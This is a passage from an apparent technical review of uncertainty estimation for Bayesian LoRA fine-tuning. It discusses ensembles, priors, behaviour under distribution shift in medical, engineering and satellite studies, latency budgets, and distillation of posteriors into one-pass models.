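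Size isn't the only cause of agreement between ensemble members. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks for data arranged as nodes and links. Under covariate shift, errors grew but the members still agreed, and averaging them improved negative log-likelihood (NLL) by less than 3%.

### Attempts to restore the uncertainty

Doyle (2025), in *BayesLoRA*, claims that adapters do become more uncertain outside their fine-tuning data. The method, which is separate from Bayesian-LoRA, leaves dropout on inside the adapter and measures the variance over 20 passes. Doyle derives a variance proportional to $\|BAx\|^2$, the squared size of the adapter's output. This supports the claim only if unfamiliar inputs produce large adapter outputs. But Doyle says that the directions producing the largest outputs are those that fine-tuning emphasized,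 and proves that inputs with $BAx = 0$ get no variance. Doyle also estimates that an adapter of rank $r$ covers about $r/d$ of all directions in a layer of width $d$, which is 0.2% for rank 8 and width 4,096.

The direct test measured variance on five sentences, using a model fine-tuned on film reviews. Two reviews from the training set had a variance of zero to five decimal places. A sentence about company earnings had 0.00124, and a string of nonsense words had 0.00032, slightly less than the ordinary remark "I've seen better films" (0.00038). The model's error rate on held-out reviews rose with variance, which is better evidence for a gate, but those reviews were familiar inputs.

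A later version of *BayesLoRA* uses the name for a different method, which learns one noise level per component. Its conclusion discusses choosing the adapter's rank and improving calibration, and no longer includes the claim about unfamiliar inputs. Because the new method makes the noise on each weight proportional to that weight's mean, a feature the adapter gives little weight adds little uncertainty, however novel it is.

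Another approach is to use a prior that favours weights whose predictions are uncertain on inputs meaningfully different from the training data, as Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025) do in *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*. If two adapters fit the plant's photographs equally well, the one whose predictions are less certain on unfamiliar items gets more posterior probability. Rudner and colleagues report better calibration, selective prediction and detection of semantic novelty on image and text tasks.

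An uncertainty-aware prior doesn't rely on disagreement appearing by itself. It assumes that the inputs that later turn up count as "meaningfully different", and that the model's features can distinguish them from familiar ones. Li and colleagues, including Rudner, studied a related technique called outlier exposure, which trains a model to be uncertain on a chosen set of outliers. It improved detection of most novel datasets but not of handwritten digits, which looked very different from the chosen outliers. It also lowered accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. An uncertainty-aware prior could lower accuracy too, since it also rewards uncertainty on inputs that the model might have classified correctly.

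Izmailov and colleagues suggest a prior that does nearly the reverse. It gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary, so unfamiliar features have little effect on the network's output. On corrupted images, this raised the Bayesian average's accuracy to about the level of a deep ensemble. Ignoring unfamiliar features is probably best when the lamp over the belt ages, but if a battery arrives and its metallic sheen is ignored, the arm's classifier could confidently label it glass. A prior that handles both cases would need to distinguish harmless new features from important ones.

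In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) make the prior depend on the new inputs as well as the training inputs. The new inputs need no labels, so the plant could photograph a few hundred items under a new lamp and use the images straight away, but it could not do the same for the first battery.

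## Uncertainty tested at new hospitals, sites and conditions

Engineers usually choose a gate's threshold on data from one place and then use it somewhere else. Papers on Bayesian LoRA mostly simulate this change by testing on a different set of questions, such as MMLU. Studies of other kinds of model have tested new hospitals, camera locations and seasons. They show that when the threshold is left unchanged, the gate can defer almost every case, or it can keep accepting cases while the model makes far more mistakes.

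### From distorted photographs to new locations

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, an early large comparison, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested uncertainty methods on images, text and advertising clicks. They distorted the images in 16 ways at five levels of intensity. With every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling gave a low expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary test images but a much higher one on heavily distorted images. On shifted advertising data, its probabilities were less accurate than the unscaled ones. Ensembles did best on most tasks, and five members gave most of the benefit.

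They found that an image network with only its last layer random did worse on distorted images than one with no randomness. This is a warning for adapters, which also leave most of the model fixed, though they usually reach more than one layer.

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) came closer to current practice by fine-tuning pretrained models on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world distribution shifts. Ensembles helped a lot for image networks. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, using an ensemble instead of a single network raised accuracy from 70.8% to 75.2% and reduced ECE from 0.140 to 0.019.

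Ensembles gave almost no benefit with DistilBERT, a small language model. In one task, models labelled online comments as toxic or not, and the researchers scored each model on the demographic group where it was least accurate. The mean confidence in the table is calculated from their figures for accuracy and signed calibration error.

| Method | Accuracy, worst group | Mean confidence, worst group | ECE, worst group | ECE, all comments |
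|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 42% | 77% | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Deep ensemble | 42% | 77% | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Variational inference, last layer | 54% | 90% | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| SWAG | 45% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The single model looked almost perfectly calibrated over all comments, but it was wrong more than half the time on the worst group. Variational inference, which learns independent Gaussians as BLoB does, was the most accurate method on that group but also the most confident. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights saved during training, was less overconfident on the worst group but underconfident on the rest.

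Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members reached the same solution because they all started from the same pretrained weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because their image ensembles still helped even though the members shared all their pretrained weights except the last layer. LoRA ensembles could well have the same problem, given how little the adapters disagreed in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' experiments. But the only language model Seligmann and colleagues tested was DistilBERT, which is far smaller than the models people now adapt.

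Batch normalization, a layer that rescales its inputs using statistics from the training images, can also cause a drop in performance at a new site. Seligmann and colleagues traced much of the loss to it on Camelyon17, the dataset where Rabanser and Papernot's gates did worse at a new hospital. Most transformers don't use batch normalization, so adapters on them should avoid this problem.

### A thyroid classifier moved to a second dataset

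Doctors use ultrasound to decide which lumps in the thyroid gland need a biopsy. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for this decision built from five copies of an image network. Each copy started from the same pretrained weights and was trained on about 3,000 images with a different random seed. This resembles adapter fine-tuning, except that training could change every weight.

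The gate first sends an image to a radiologist if the mutual information between the five predictions is above a threshold. Otherwise, it uses the average probability of cancer. It suggests no biopsy if that probability is low, recommends a biopsy if it is high, and sends the image to the radiologist if it is in between. The researchers set the probability thresholds so that, on 400 held-out images, at least 98% of the no-biopsy suggestions and 95% of the biopsy recommendations were right.

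All the images so far came from one dataset, TN5000. The researchers then froze an ensemble and its thresholds and applied them to 614 images from another dataset, TN3K. The AUC for telling malignant from benign nodules fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190.

Under a policy designed to let 80% of images through the mutual-information stage, referrals to a radiologist rose from 31% on the first dataset to 63% on the second. Referrals on the second dataset reached 84% under a stricter policy designed to let through 50%, so the difference between 31% and 84% partly reflects the change in threshold.

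The study's counts also give the error rate among automatic decisions. On TN5000, the 80% policy decided 3,443 images automatically and got 162 wrong, or 4.7%. Fourteen of those errors were cancers with a suggestion of no biopsy, and 148 were benign nodules with a recommendation for one. On TN3K the errors were much more frequent:

| Share meant to pass the first stage | Referred to a radiologist | Decided automatically | Wrong | Error rate |
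|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| 70% | 70% | 184 | 62 | 34% |
| 80% | 63% | 227 | 83 | 37% |
| 90% | 74% | 158 | 35 | 22% |
| 95% | 74% | 160 | 35 | 22% |

Referrals go up again at 90%, presumably because the probability thresholds had to be stricter to keep 95% of biopsy recommendations right on TN5000.

Without a gate, taking the likelier answer for every TN3K image would have been wrong 33% of the time, so the 80% policy had a higher error rate than no gate. Nearly all the policy's automatic decisions were recommendations for biopsy, and the ensemble classified nodules as malignant too often on TN3K. It was wrong for 45% of the images it classified as malignant, compared with 16% of those it classified as benign.

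Part of the trouble is that 71% of the TN5000 nodules are malignant and only 38% of those in TN3K. If each kind of nodule looked the same in both datasets, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds of cancer by

$$\frac{0.38/0.62}{0.71/0.29} \approx 0.25$$

so a calibrated probability of 0.80 on the first dataset would correspond to 0.50 on the second. Reweighting the TN5000 results to the new mix gives 44% referrals and an error rate of 12%. The mix therefore explains a fair part of the extra referrals but less than a quarter of the extra errors. The rest must come from differences in the images, including how the researchers cropped them. A Bayesian adapter calibrated on the old mix would have the same problem with the odds, since the correction doesn't depend on which weights are random.

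Only six TN3K images received a suggestion of no biopsy, and none of them showed cancer. By Geifman and El-Yaniv's formula, six correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to 39%.

If the 80% policy kept all 100 of the 50% policy's automatic decisions on TN3K, it added 127 more. Of those, 61 were wrong, which is little better than guessing. Referring most of those 127 cases, as the 50% policy did, therefore seems justified, and loosening the threshold would not have made the system useful again.

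The thresholds were unstable even before the move. Across five splits of TN5000, the probability needed for a biopsy recommendation ranged from 0.55 to 0.92, and the referral rate from 23% to 39%.

### Why mutual information ranked errors worse

Sadib and colleagues chose mutual information to test whether disagreement could identify unreliable predictions. They also measured how well it ranked errors on TN5000, using the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages.

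| Score | Average selective risk |
|---|---|
| Mutual information, five networks | 4.5% |
| Variance, five networks | 3.6% |
| One minus the largest probability, five networks | 3.1% |
| One minus the largest probability, one network | 3.2% |

A single network's ordinary confidence ranked errors better than the mutual information of five networks, at a fifth of the computation.

The study doesn't explain the result, but it probably has the same cause as the crushed cup and the perfume bottle. Mutual information doesn't measure uncertainty that all the members share. Suppose the five networks give a nodule probabilities of cancer between 0.50 and 0.58. The nodule would pass the first stage because its mutual information would be below the thresholds, which ranged from 0.0065 to 0.0111 nats across the five splits (one nat is 1.44 bits). Yet if the average probability is accurate, the more likely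 answer would be wrong over 40% of the time.

Variance makes the same mistake in a milder form. With two classes and an average probability $\bar p$,

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{\text{variance}}{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

The denominator is small when the average prediction is confident, so mutual information exaggerates disagreement about confident predictions. This fits how the scores ranked in the study.

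The second stage masked most of the harm from a poor first-stage score, because it refers nodules with an average predicted probability near 0.5 anyway. Referrals stayed between 30% and 32% whichever score the first stage used. However, the system suggested no biopsy for 0.39% of cancers when that score was mutual information, compared with 0.14% when it was the largest probability. These findings apply directly to Bayesian adapters, because the scores depend only on the predicted probabilities.

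Thresholds near 0.01 are also fragile. On TN3K, a first stage designed to pass half of the images passed only 20.5%. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity without any shift in the data. Its Bayesian networks gave very small uncertainty scores, and for some uncertainty methods, a small change in the threshold could make the gate defer every image.

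### Engineering predictions under graded shift

Some models predict a number and give an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals, which is different from a gate's coverage. A narrow interval that misses the true value is equivalent to a confident error.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured interval coverage for 12 methods on seven datasets. They divided each dataset in three ways:

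- **No shift.** They split the data at random.
- **Soft shift.** The new cases leaned towards one end of a variable such as temperature, but overlapped with the old ones.
- **Hard shift.** In five datasets the new cases lay entirely outside the old range. For example, models trained on concrete up to 28 days old had to predict the strength of older concrete. The other two datasets introduced a new type of engine fault and an air-quality sensor's first winter.

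They tuned every method on the old data only. The table gives average interval coverage for some of the methods.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 54% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% |
| Split conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Weighted conformal prediction, where it answered | 96% | 95% | 88% |
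| *Share of cases it declined* | 5% | 22% | 85% |

Weighted conformal prediction is the only one of the 12 methods that can abstain, which it does by returning an infinite interval. It gives calibration cases more weight the more they resemble the new ones, and abstains when too few do. Under soft shift, it abstained on 54% of cases in a dataset of building designs, where the weighted calibration set was equivalent to only 12 equally weighted cases. On the four datasets where this effective size was above 120, it abstained on at most 1%. Supplying the exact weights didn't help, so the cause was a shortage of relevant labelled cases. A team with a few hundred labels would probably face the same shortage.

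Declining most cases didn't make the remaining answers safe. On old concrete, the method answered only 3% of cases, about eight per run, and its intervals contained the true value for 67% of them. On engines with a new fault, it answered 63% of cases because the sensor readings looked familiar. Its intervals contained the true value for 97% of those, but this coverage wasn't guaranteed because the relation between readings and remaining life had changed.

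The deep ensemble failed differently, with intervals that were far too narrow but wider where its errors were larger (median rank correlation of 0.65 under hard shift). A gate could use that ranking if someone reset its threshold with labelled cases from the new conditions. The Gaussian process's intervals could be too wide to support any decision. With one common setting, they contained every true value for a ship's turbine but were twice as wide as the entire range of values.

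These models were small and not pretrained, so the 54% figure does not predict how a Bayesian adapter would perform. However, the limits of tuning on old data do carry over. Settings that improved the intervals on old validation data also tended to improve them under soft shift (a correlation of 0.40), but not under hard shift (0.04). Laplace-LoRA's $\lambda$ and the tolerance in Training-Free Bayesianization are also set using familiar data, so there is little reason to expect them to suit a very different site.

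When the calibration set contained readings from engines the model had trained on, interval coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 points, even without a shift. TN5000 has no patient identifiers, so the thyroid classifier's results before the move could be inflated for a similar reason. A recycling plant could avoid this problem by holding out whole days or deliveries instead of single photographs.

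### Confident predictions on clouded images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case of a gate accepting errors. They trained a small classifier on the features of each of 16 frozen image encoders to label satellite and aerial images, then added simulated cloud and other corruptions to the images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet gates based on confidence still accepted nearly every image.

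Temperature scaling and ensembles could not offset the loss of calibration. A Gaussian-process classifier on the frozen features roughly halved expected calibration error (ECE) on images with severe cloud, but tripled it on clean images.

Pretraining on satellite images made the overconfidence worse. On two datasets where all the encoders received the same colour images, those pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an ECE of 0.44 under severe cloud, compared with 0.25 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Both groups had an ECE of about 0.02 on clean images. The satellite encoders' features changed less under corruption than those of the other encoders, but lost just as much information about the right answer.

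As with the frosted plastic bottle, a posterior can't reflect a change that barely affects the frozen features. An adapter is somewhat less limited than a classifier on top, because it can change features inside the network, but fine-tuning on clear images doesn't train it to preserve signs of cloud. The clouds were simulated, and the heaviest may have hidden the answer from people too, in which case a gate should certainly have deferred.

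### What each failure costs when time is short

The recycling plant's costs, 1 for a deferral and 20 for an error, put both kinds of failure on one scale. The thyroid rows therefore show what a recycling plant with the same deferral and error rates would pay, not the medical cost.

| Gate | Deferred | Wrong actions, share of all cases | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched-off arm | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
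| Thyroid, TN5000, 80% policy | 31% | 3% | 0.96 |
| Thyroid, TN3K, 50% policy | 84% | 4% | 1.6 |
| Thyroid, TN3K, 80% policy | 63% | 14% | 3.3 |
| Clouded satellite images | about 0% | about 85% | about 17 |

These figures hold only if the fallback can keep up. If the belt carries 60 items a minute and the arm defers 31% of them, the person at the end has about 3.2 seconds for each deferred item. At 84% they have about 1.2 seconds, so they will miss more items and each deferral will be less useful. Making the model faster wouldn't help. Sadib and colleagues' five networks needed only 45 milliseconds per image, and the radiologist's time was the limit.

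Excessive deferral is easy to notice, since anyone can count deferrals without knowing the right answers. Confident errors can leave the deferral rate unchanged, and with a limit of 100 milliseconds nobody can check an item before the arm moves. The main way to find these errors is to collect labels afterwards. Lawal and colleagues suggest watching for a rise in prediction error on a few labelled cases, because in their tests it correlated with the loss of interval coverage (a coefficient of 0.74). At the plant, that means regularly checking some of the items the arm has already sorted, since the person at the end of the belt sees only the ones it did not sort.

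## Measurements of compute and latency

According to published timings, a model that takes 30 milliseconds per pass has time for two to four posterior samples within the recycling arm's limit of 100 milliseconds. Tests of most Bayesian versions of LoRA use ten samples. Some methods need only one pass, but most of these do not measure disagreement between samples.

### Where the time goes

BLoB, ScalaBL, DALorRA and the other sampling methods spend most of their time on forward passes, one for every posterior sample. Drawing the random numbers is quick, but noise in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so each sample requires running nearly all of the frozen model again. ScalaBL, which draws 8 random numbers per adapted matrix, should therefore be hardly faster than BLoB, which draws 32,768. Samplawski and colleagues confirmed this by timing language models with 0.6 to 14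 billion parameters. Every sampling method was much slower than standard LoRA, and none was much faster than the others.

Laplace-LoRA runs one forward pass, plus one backward pass per class to compute its Jacobian (the matrix of gradients $J_x$). When most weights are frozen, a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so two classes should take about as much as three forward passes, and ten classes about as much as eleven. In Samplawski and colleagues' tests, Laplace-LoRA was slower than standard LoRA, and its peak memory grew much faster with model size. A forward pass can discard each layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass uses them again.

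Using several posterior samples also increases the memory needed to generate text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every earlier token, it stores two vectors per layer, called the key and the value, to avoid recomputing them for each new token. An adapter that alters keys or values makes these vectors different for every posterior sample, so each sample needs its own cache of keys and values. Adapters on other parts of the network have the same effect from the next layer upwards, because they change that layer's input. For LLaMA2-7B in 16-bit numbers, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 0.5 gigabytes with standard LoRA and 5 gigabytes with ten samples. If only the output layer is random, all samples can share one cache.

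### Sequential and batched samples

Samplawski and colleagues ran their ten samples one after another, which kept peak memory about the same as for standard LoRA but made the total delay the sum of the ten samples' delays. The alternative is to put ten copies of the input into one batch and give each copy its own adapter noise.

The time this saves depends on the length of the input. A graphics processor must read the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. An H100, a common data-centre processor, can read about 3.35 trillion bytes and perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Each weight occupies two bytes and takes part in two operations per token, so reading and arithmetic take equally long at about 300 tokens. Below that, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so extra samples add almost no time. Ten copies of a 20-token command should take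 little longer than one, but ten copies of a 300-token prompt could take almost ten times as long.

Batching therefore suits text generation, where each sample adds one token at a time. It would help the plant much less, because a vision-language model often turns a photograph into several hundred tokens.

### Which methods fit into 100 milliseconds

*Bayesian-LoRA* compares inference times on the two-choice Winogrande questions, measured on an H100. The table applies the paper's ratios to a model that takes 30 milliseconds with standard LoRA.

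| Method | Time relative to standard LoRA | Time for the 30 ms model | Within 100 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 1.0 | 30 ms | yes |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 2 samples | 1.5 | 45 ms | yes |
| Laplace-LoRA, last layer only | 1.9 | 57 ms | yes |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 2.8 | 84 ms | yes |
| Deep ensemble, 3 adapters | about 3 | 90 ms | yes |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 4 samples | about 4 | 120 ms | no |
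| Laplace-LoRA, all adapted layers | 4.4 | 131 ms | no |
| BLoB, 4 samples | 6.3 | 189 ms | no |

The 100 milliseconds also have to cover the camera and the arm's controller. If those take 20 milliseconds together, the model has 80 left, and both the four-sample version of Bayesian-LoRA and the ensemble are too slow.

The ratios for Bayesian-LoRA look optimistic. Going from two samples to four adds 1.27 standard passes, or 0.64 per sample. At that rate, a single sample would take 0.88 of a standard pass, making it faster than standard LoRA even though it does more work. The paper doesn't explain how a sample can take less time than a pass. If each sample took a full pass, two would need 60 milliseconds and four would need 120, so the plant should count on no more than two or three samples until its engineers have timed the method on their own hardware.

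BLoB's ratio may be too high. Zhang and colleagues timed ten samples on an A40, an older and slower processor, and found that BLoB took about 10 times as long as standard LoRA, or the time of one standard pass per sample. At that rate, four samples from the 30-millisecond model would take 120 milliseconds instead of 189, which is still too long, but three would take 90. In the same tests, ten samples took 3.6 to 7.0 times as long as standard LoRA with C-LoRA and 4.4 to 7.8 times with DALorRA. Even at the lowest of these ratios, ten samples from the 30-millisecond model would take about 107 milliseconds.

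The random error in the averaged probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so going from ten samples to two makes it about 2.2 times as large. *Bayesian-LoRA* directly compares sample counts on predicting the next token in Wikipedia articles. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 1.75 with standard LoRA, 1.71 with one posterior sample and 1.66 with two. Most of the gain over standard LoRA was available within the plant's budget, but one or two samples give little information about disagreement.

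### Average and worst-case latency

All of these ratios come from average times, but a deadline applies to each photograph. Zhang and colleagues' standard LoRA model took 104 seconds to evaluate the Winogrande questions. If that was one run through the 1,267 test questions, the average was 82 milliseconds per question. But if the questions were processed in batches of four, as in training, each answer took about 330 milliseconds. Timings for an arm that handles one item at a time need to be measured with a batch size of one.

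Taking several samples in sequence also makes a late answer more likely. Suppose each pass has a 1% chance of a pause long enough to miss the deadline, for instance because another program is using the processor. If the pauses are independent, the chance of a late answer is 1% with one pass, 3.9% with four and 9.6% with ten, even though the pauses might barely change the average time.

Sampling can limit this damage because the system can average whichever samples have finished by the deadline, provided at least one has. Engineers would then need a separate threshold for each number of samples, because two samples can show much less disagreement than ten when average confidence is high. If the samples run in a single batch, they finish together, so there is no partial answer to use.

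### What delay did to a simulated car

A late answer at the recycling plant means one missed item, but a delay in controlling a moving vehicle can have much worse consequences, as Weng and Yun (2026) found in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*. They used the driving simulator CARLA to test networks that turn images from one camera directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. At each delay, each network drove four routes with three levels of traffic, for 12 runs in total. While the network's next command was delayed, the car kept following the previous one.

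| Delay between camera and action | Runs that completed the route | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 ms | 92–100% | 0–25% |
| 200 ms | 0–8% | 83–100% |

At 150 milliseconds, collisions rose sharply and fewer runs reached the end of the route. Weng and Yun describe this as a cliff.

They also give a formula for the distance that a car needs to stop:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} + vL$$

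where $v$ is the speed, $a_{\max}$ the strongest braking and $L$ the delay. At 10 metres per second with braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 9.3 metres with a delay of 100 milliseconds and 10.3 metres with 200. One extra metre hardly seems enough to turn near-perfect driving into near-certain collision. Steering probably did more of the damage, since the car corrected for a position it had already left.

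The experiment also changed delay and command rate together. At these longer delays, Weng and Yun set the interval between commands equal to the delay, so a car with a 200-millisecond delay received only five commands a second. A system that started a new pass before the last one finished could send commands more often, and might perform better at the same delay. With only 12 runs per setting, the exact delay at which performance drops sharply is also uncertain.

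This test did not include an uncertainty gate, but it suggests how much delay one could add. If a driving network took 50 milliseconds per pass, two samples of Bayesian-LoRA would take about 76 milliseconds at the published ratio. Four would take about 140 milliseconds, close to the point where the simulated car began to crash. The better uncertainty estimate would then have to prevent more collisions than the delay causes.

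### Average weights instead of average predictions

Using a trained posterior takes the least compute when the model runs once with the average of its weights. This means setting $A$ to its mean $M$ for BLoB, and replacing each on/off switch with its probability of being on for DALorRA. A single run takes little or no more time than standard LoRA, but it provides no disagreement between samples to measure.

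The confidence can change as well. In the earlier example with a single random weight, averaging over the posterior lowered the confidence on one photograph from 0.88 to 0.77, so a gate that requires 0.8 would reject the prediction. Using only the average weight would leave the confidence at 0.88, and the gate would accept the prediction.

Average weights can still be better calibrated than standard LoRA, presumably because training with noise makes their predictions less extreme. *Dist2ill* (Zhao, Tsang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on elementary science questions and tested on both similar and less familiar questions. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE). Its last row is the paper's one-pass method, which trains a single model to imitate BLoB.

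| Method | Passes | Familiar questions | Harder school science | College chemistry | College physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 1 | 9.8% | 14.5% | 32.5% | 38.4% |
| BLoB, average weights | 1 | 6.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| BLoB, ten samples | 10 | 2.9% | 5.6% | 16.7% | 12.8% |
| Dist2ill | 1 | 2.6% | 5.5% | 13.7% | 15.7% |

Using the average weights gave 37% to 51% of the improvement from ten samples. Zhang and colleagues found a larger share with the same base model and test sets, at least 68% for BLoB and 72% for DALorRA.

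The share was much smaller on the version of Winogrande with only 640 training questions, where average weights gave 27% of the improvement for BLoB and 33% for DALorRA in Zhang and colleagues' tests. This is a serious drawback for a plant with a few hundred labelled photographs, since Bayesian methods otherwise help most when training sets are small.

### Randomness in the last layer only

If only the adapter on the output layer is random, the system can run the rest of the model once and reuse the result for every sample. Laplace-LoRA doesn't even need a backward pass in this case. Call the features that enter the output layer $h$. The adapter's contribution to the logit of class $c$ is

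$$\sum_j B_{cj} \sum_k A_{jk} h_k$$

so the gradient with respect to $B_{cj}$ is $\sum_k A_{jk} h_k$, and with respect to $A_{jk}$ it is $B_{cj} h_k$. Both follow from numbers that the forward pass has already computed. The method should therefore take little longer than standard LoRA, and the measured ratio of 1.9 probably reflects software that doesn't use this shortcut.

*Bayesian-LoRA* includes results that help show how this saving affects calibration. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on elementary science questions and tested it on exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. The last column gives the average ECE over those four subjects.

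| Method | Relative time | ECE, familiar questions | ECE, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 1.0 | 9.8% | 35.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.0 | 7.2% | 18.2% |
| Laplace-LoRA, last layer | 1.9 | 5.4% | 34.3% |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 2.8 | 5.7% | 15.2% |
| Laplace-LoRA, all adapted layers | 4.4 | 3.5% | 17.2% |

On familiar questions, the last-layer method gave most of the benefit of the full method. On new subjects, its ECE was almost as bad as standard LoRA's, but its NLL was better, averaging 1.34 compared with 2.08 for standard LoRA and 1.39 for the full method. None of these NLLs is impressive, because assigning a probability of 25% to each of four answers would score 1.39.

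Temperature scaling is the stronger baseline for Laplace-LoRA. It needs one pass and a validation set, and on the new subjects its ECE was within a percentage point of that of the full Laplace method, which takes over four times as long. Their NLLs differed by at most 0.05 in each subject. Bayesian-LoRA did better than both on average, but worse on engineering. These results show that extra computation doesn't reliably improve calibration, but they don't show how well each method ranks errors, which matters most for a gate with a tuned threshold.

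### Distilling a posterior into one model

Distillation moves the cost of sampling from use to training. A slow "teacher" makes predictions for many inputs, and a fast "student" learns to give the same predictions in one pass. In Dist2ill's version for classification, the teacher is BLoB and the student minimizes

$$E_x\left[\text{KL}\left(p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

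where $p_{\text{teacher}}$ is the average over posterior samples. Training starts by emphasizing the teacher's most likely answer and gradually shifts to the full set of probabilities, because matching the full set from the start can be unstable. The inputs need no labels, so the plant could use the thousands of photographs that its camera takes every day.

If three posterior samples give probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.45 that a bottle is glass, an ideal student returns their mean, 0.78. It returns the same value for a bottle to which all three samples assign 0.78. A gate that uses the largest probability or entropy works just as well with the student, but one that uses mutual information can no longer distinguish the two bottles.

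Zhao and colleagues tested the student under shift. In the table of Llama-3.1-8B results, its ECE was close to the teacher's on harder school science and college chemistry and somewhat worse on physics. The chemistry and physics sets hold only about a hundred questions each, so small differences there mean little. On easier school science questions, the student's ECE was 4.9% and the teacher's was 2.5%. The student was also less accurate than the teacher on all four unfamiliar sets, by 1 to 5 percentage points.

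Zhao and colleagues state that Dist2ill had the best ECE on all six of their familiar test sets. Their results support this only among one-pass methods; with the sampling methods and Laplace-LoRA included, it was best on three. That is still a very good result with a tenth of BLoB's passes, and it makes distillation the strongest one-pass option measured so far.

Training makes the student's predictions match the teacher's on the photographs in the training set, but it does not ensure that they match on a battery if none of those photographs showed one. BLoB's samples might then give different predictions for the battery while the student's prediction stays confident. Zhao and colleagues found that the method was sensitive to small datasets, and they added paraphrased questions to compensate.

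For text generation, Dist2ill distills a different kind of sampling, in which the teacher generates many chains of reasoning with one set of weights. The student is trained to generate several candidate answers in one response, with a probability for each. On a set of mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE of a four-billion-parameter model from 16.4% to 9.0%. The average response grew from 754 to 1,013 tokens, so a single call can still take about a third longer.

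### A student that keeps the disagreement

Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, try to preserve disagreement in one pass. Their student outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. It has one positive number $\alpha_c$ per class, computed from the logit $z_c$:

$$\alpha_c = 1 + \log(1 + e^{z_c}), \qquad \bar p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_c \alpha_c$$

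The ratio $\bar p_c$ is the average probability of class $c$, and a larger total $\alpha_0$ means the probabilities vary less around that average. Training fits the Dirichlet distribution to the teacher's separate predictions rather than to their average.

If the student outputs $\alpha = (50, 50)$ for one item and $\alpha = (2, 2)$ for another, both have an average probability of 0.5 for glass, but the epistemic part of the uncertainty is 0.007 bits for the first and 0.16 bits for the second. A gate can therefore distinguish a blurred photograph, such as the first, from an unusual item, such as the second, after one pass.

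The formula limits how much disagreement the student can represent. Every $\alpha_c$ is greater than 1, so with two classes the epistemic part of the uncertainty stays below 0.28 bits. If two posterior samples give the same class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the epistemic part is 0.53 bits. The student can therefore represent wide uncertainty around an average, but not a teacher whose samples split between opposite predictions.

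Nemani and colleagues used two teachers, one that varied the wording of the prompt with fixed weights and one that used Laplace-LoRA. The students were 11 to 36 times faster than the prompt-based teacher. They report no such timings for the Laplace-LoRA teacher, which drew 10,000 samples to make its predictions as exact as possible.

Students of Laplace-LoRA performed similarly to their teacher on familiar data. On Amazon reviews, the Dirichlet student's ECE was 0.010 and the teacher's was 0.009. On Yahoo Answers questions, the student was slightly more accurate and better calibrated than its teacher. Students of the prompt-based teacher were not always as well calibrated as their teacher. On a set of YouTube comments, the Dirichlet student's ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.031 for the prompt-based teacher.

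To test the method under distribution shift, Nemani and colleagues trained students of the prompt-based teacher on Amazon reviews and measured how well epistemic uncertainty separated those reviews from other texts. The results are only indirect evidence about Bayesian fine-tuning because the students learned from a prompt-based teacher.

| Unfamiliar texts | AUROC, teacher | AUROC, Dirichlet student |
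|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| YouTube comments | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The Yahoo result is hard to interpret because the Yahoo questions have ten possible answers and the reviews have two, and uncertainty can be higher with ten answers whether or not the model recognizes the input as unfamiliar. On film reviews, the student did far better than its teacher, so the signal can't just be a copy of the teacher's disagreement. Nemani and colleagues attribute it to side effects of the training or of the Dirichlet form. Film reviews have the same two possible answers as Amazon reviews, so a gate that deferred on every film review might reject many correct predictions.

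### Flow fields and early exits

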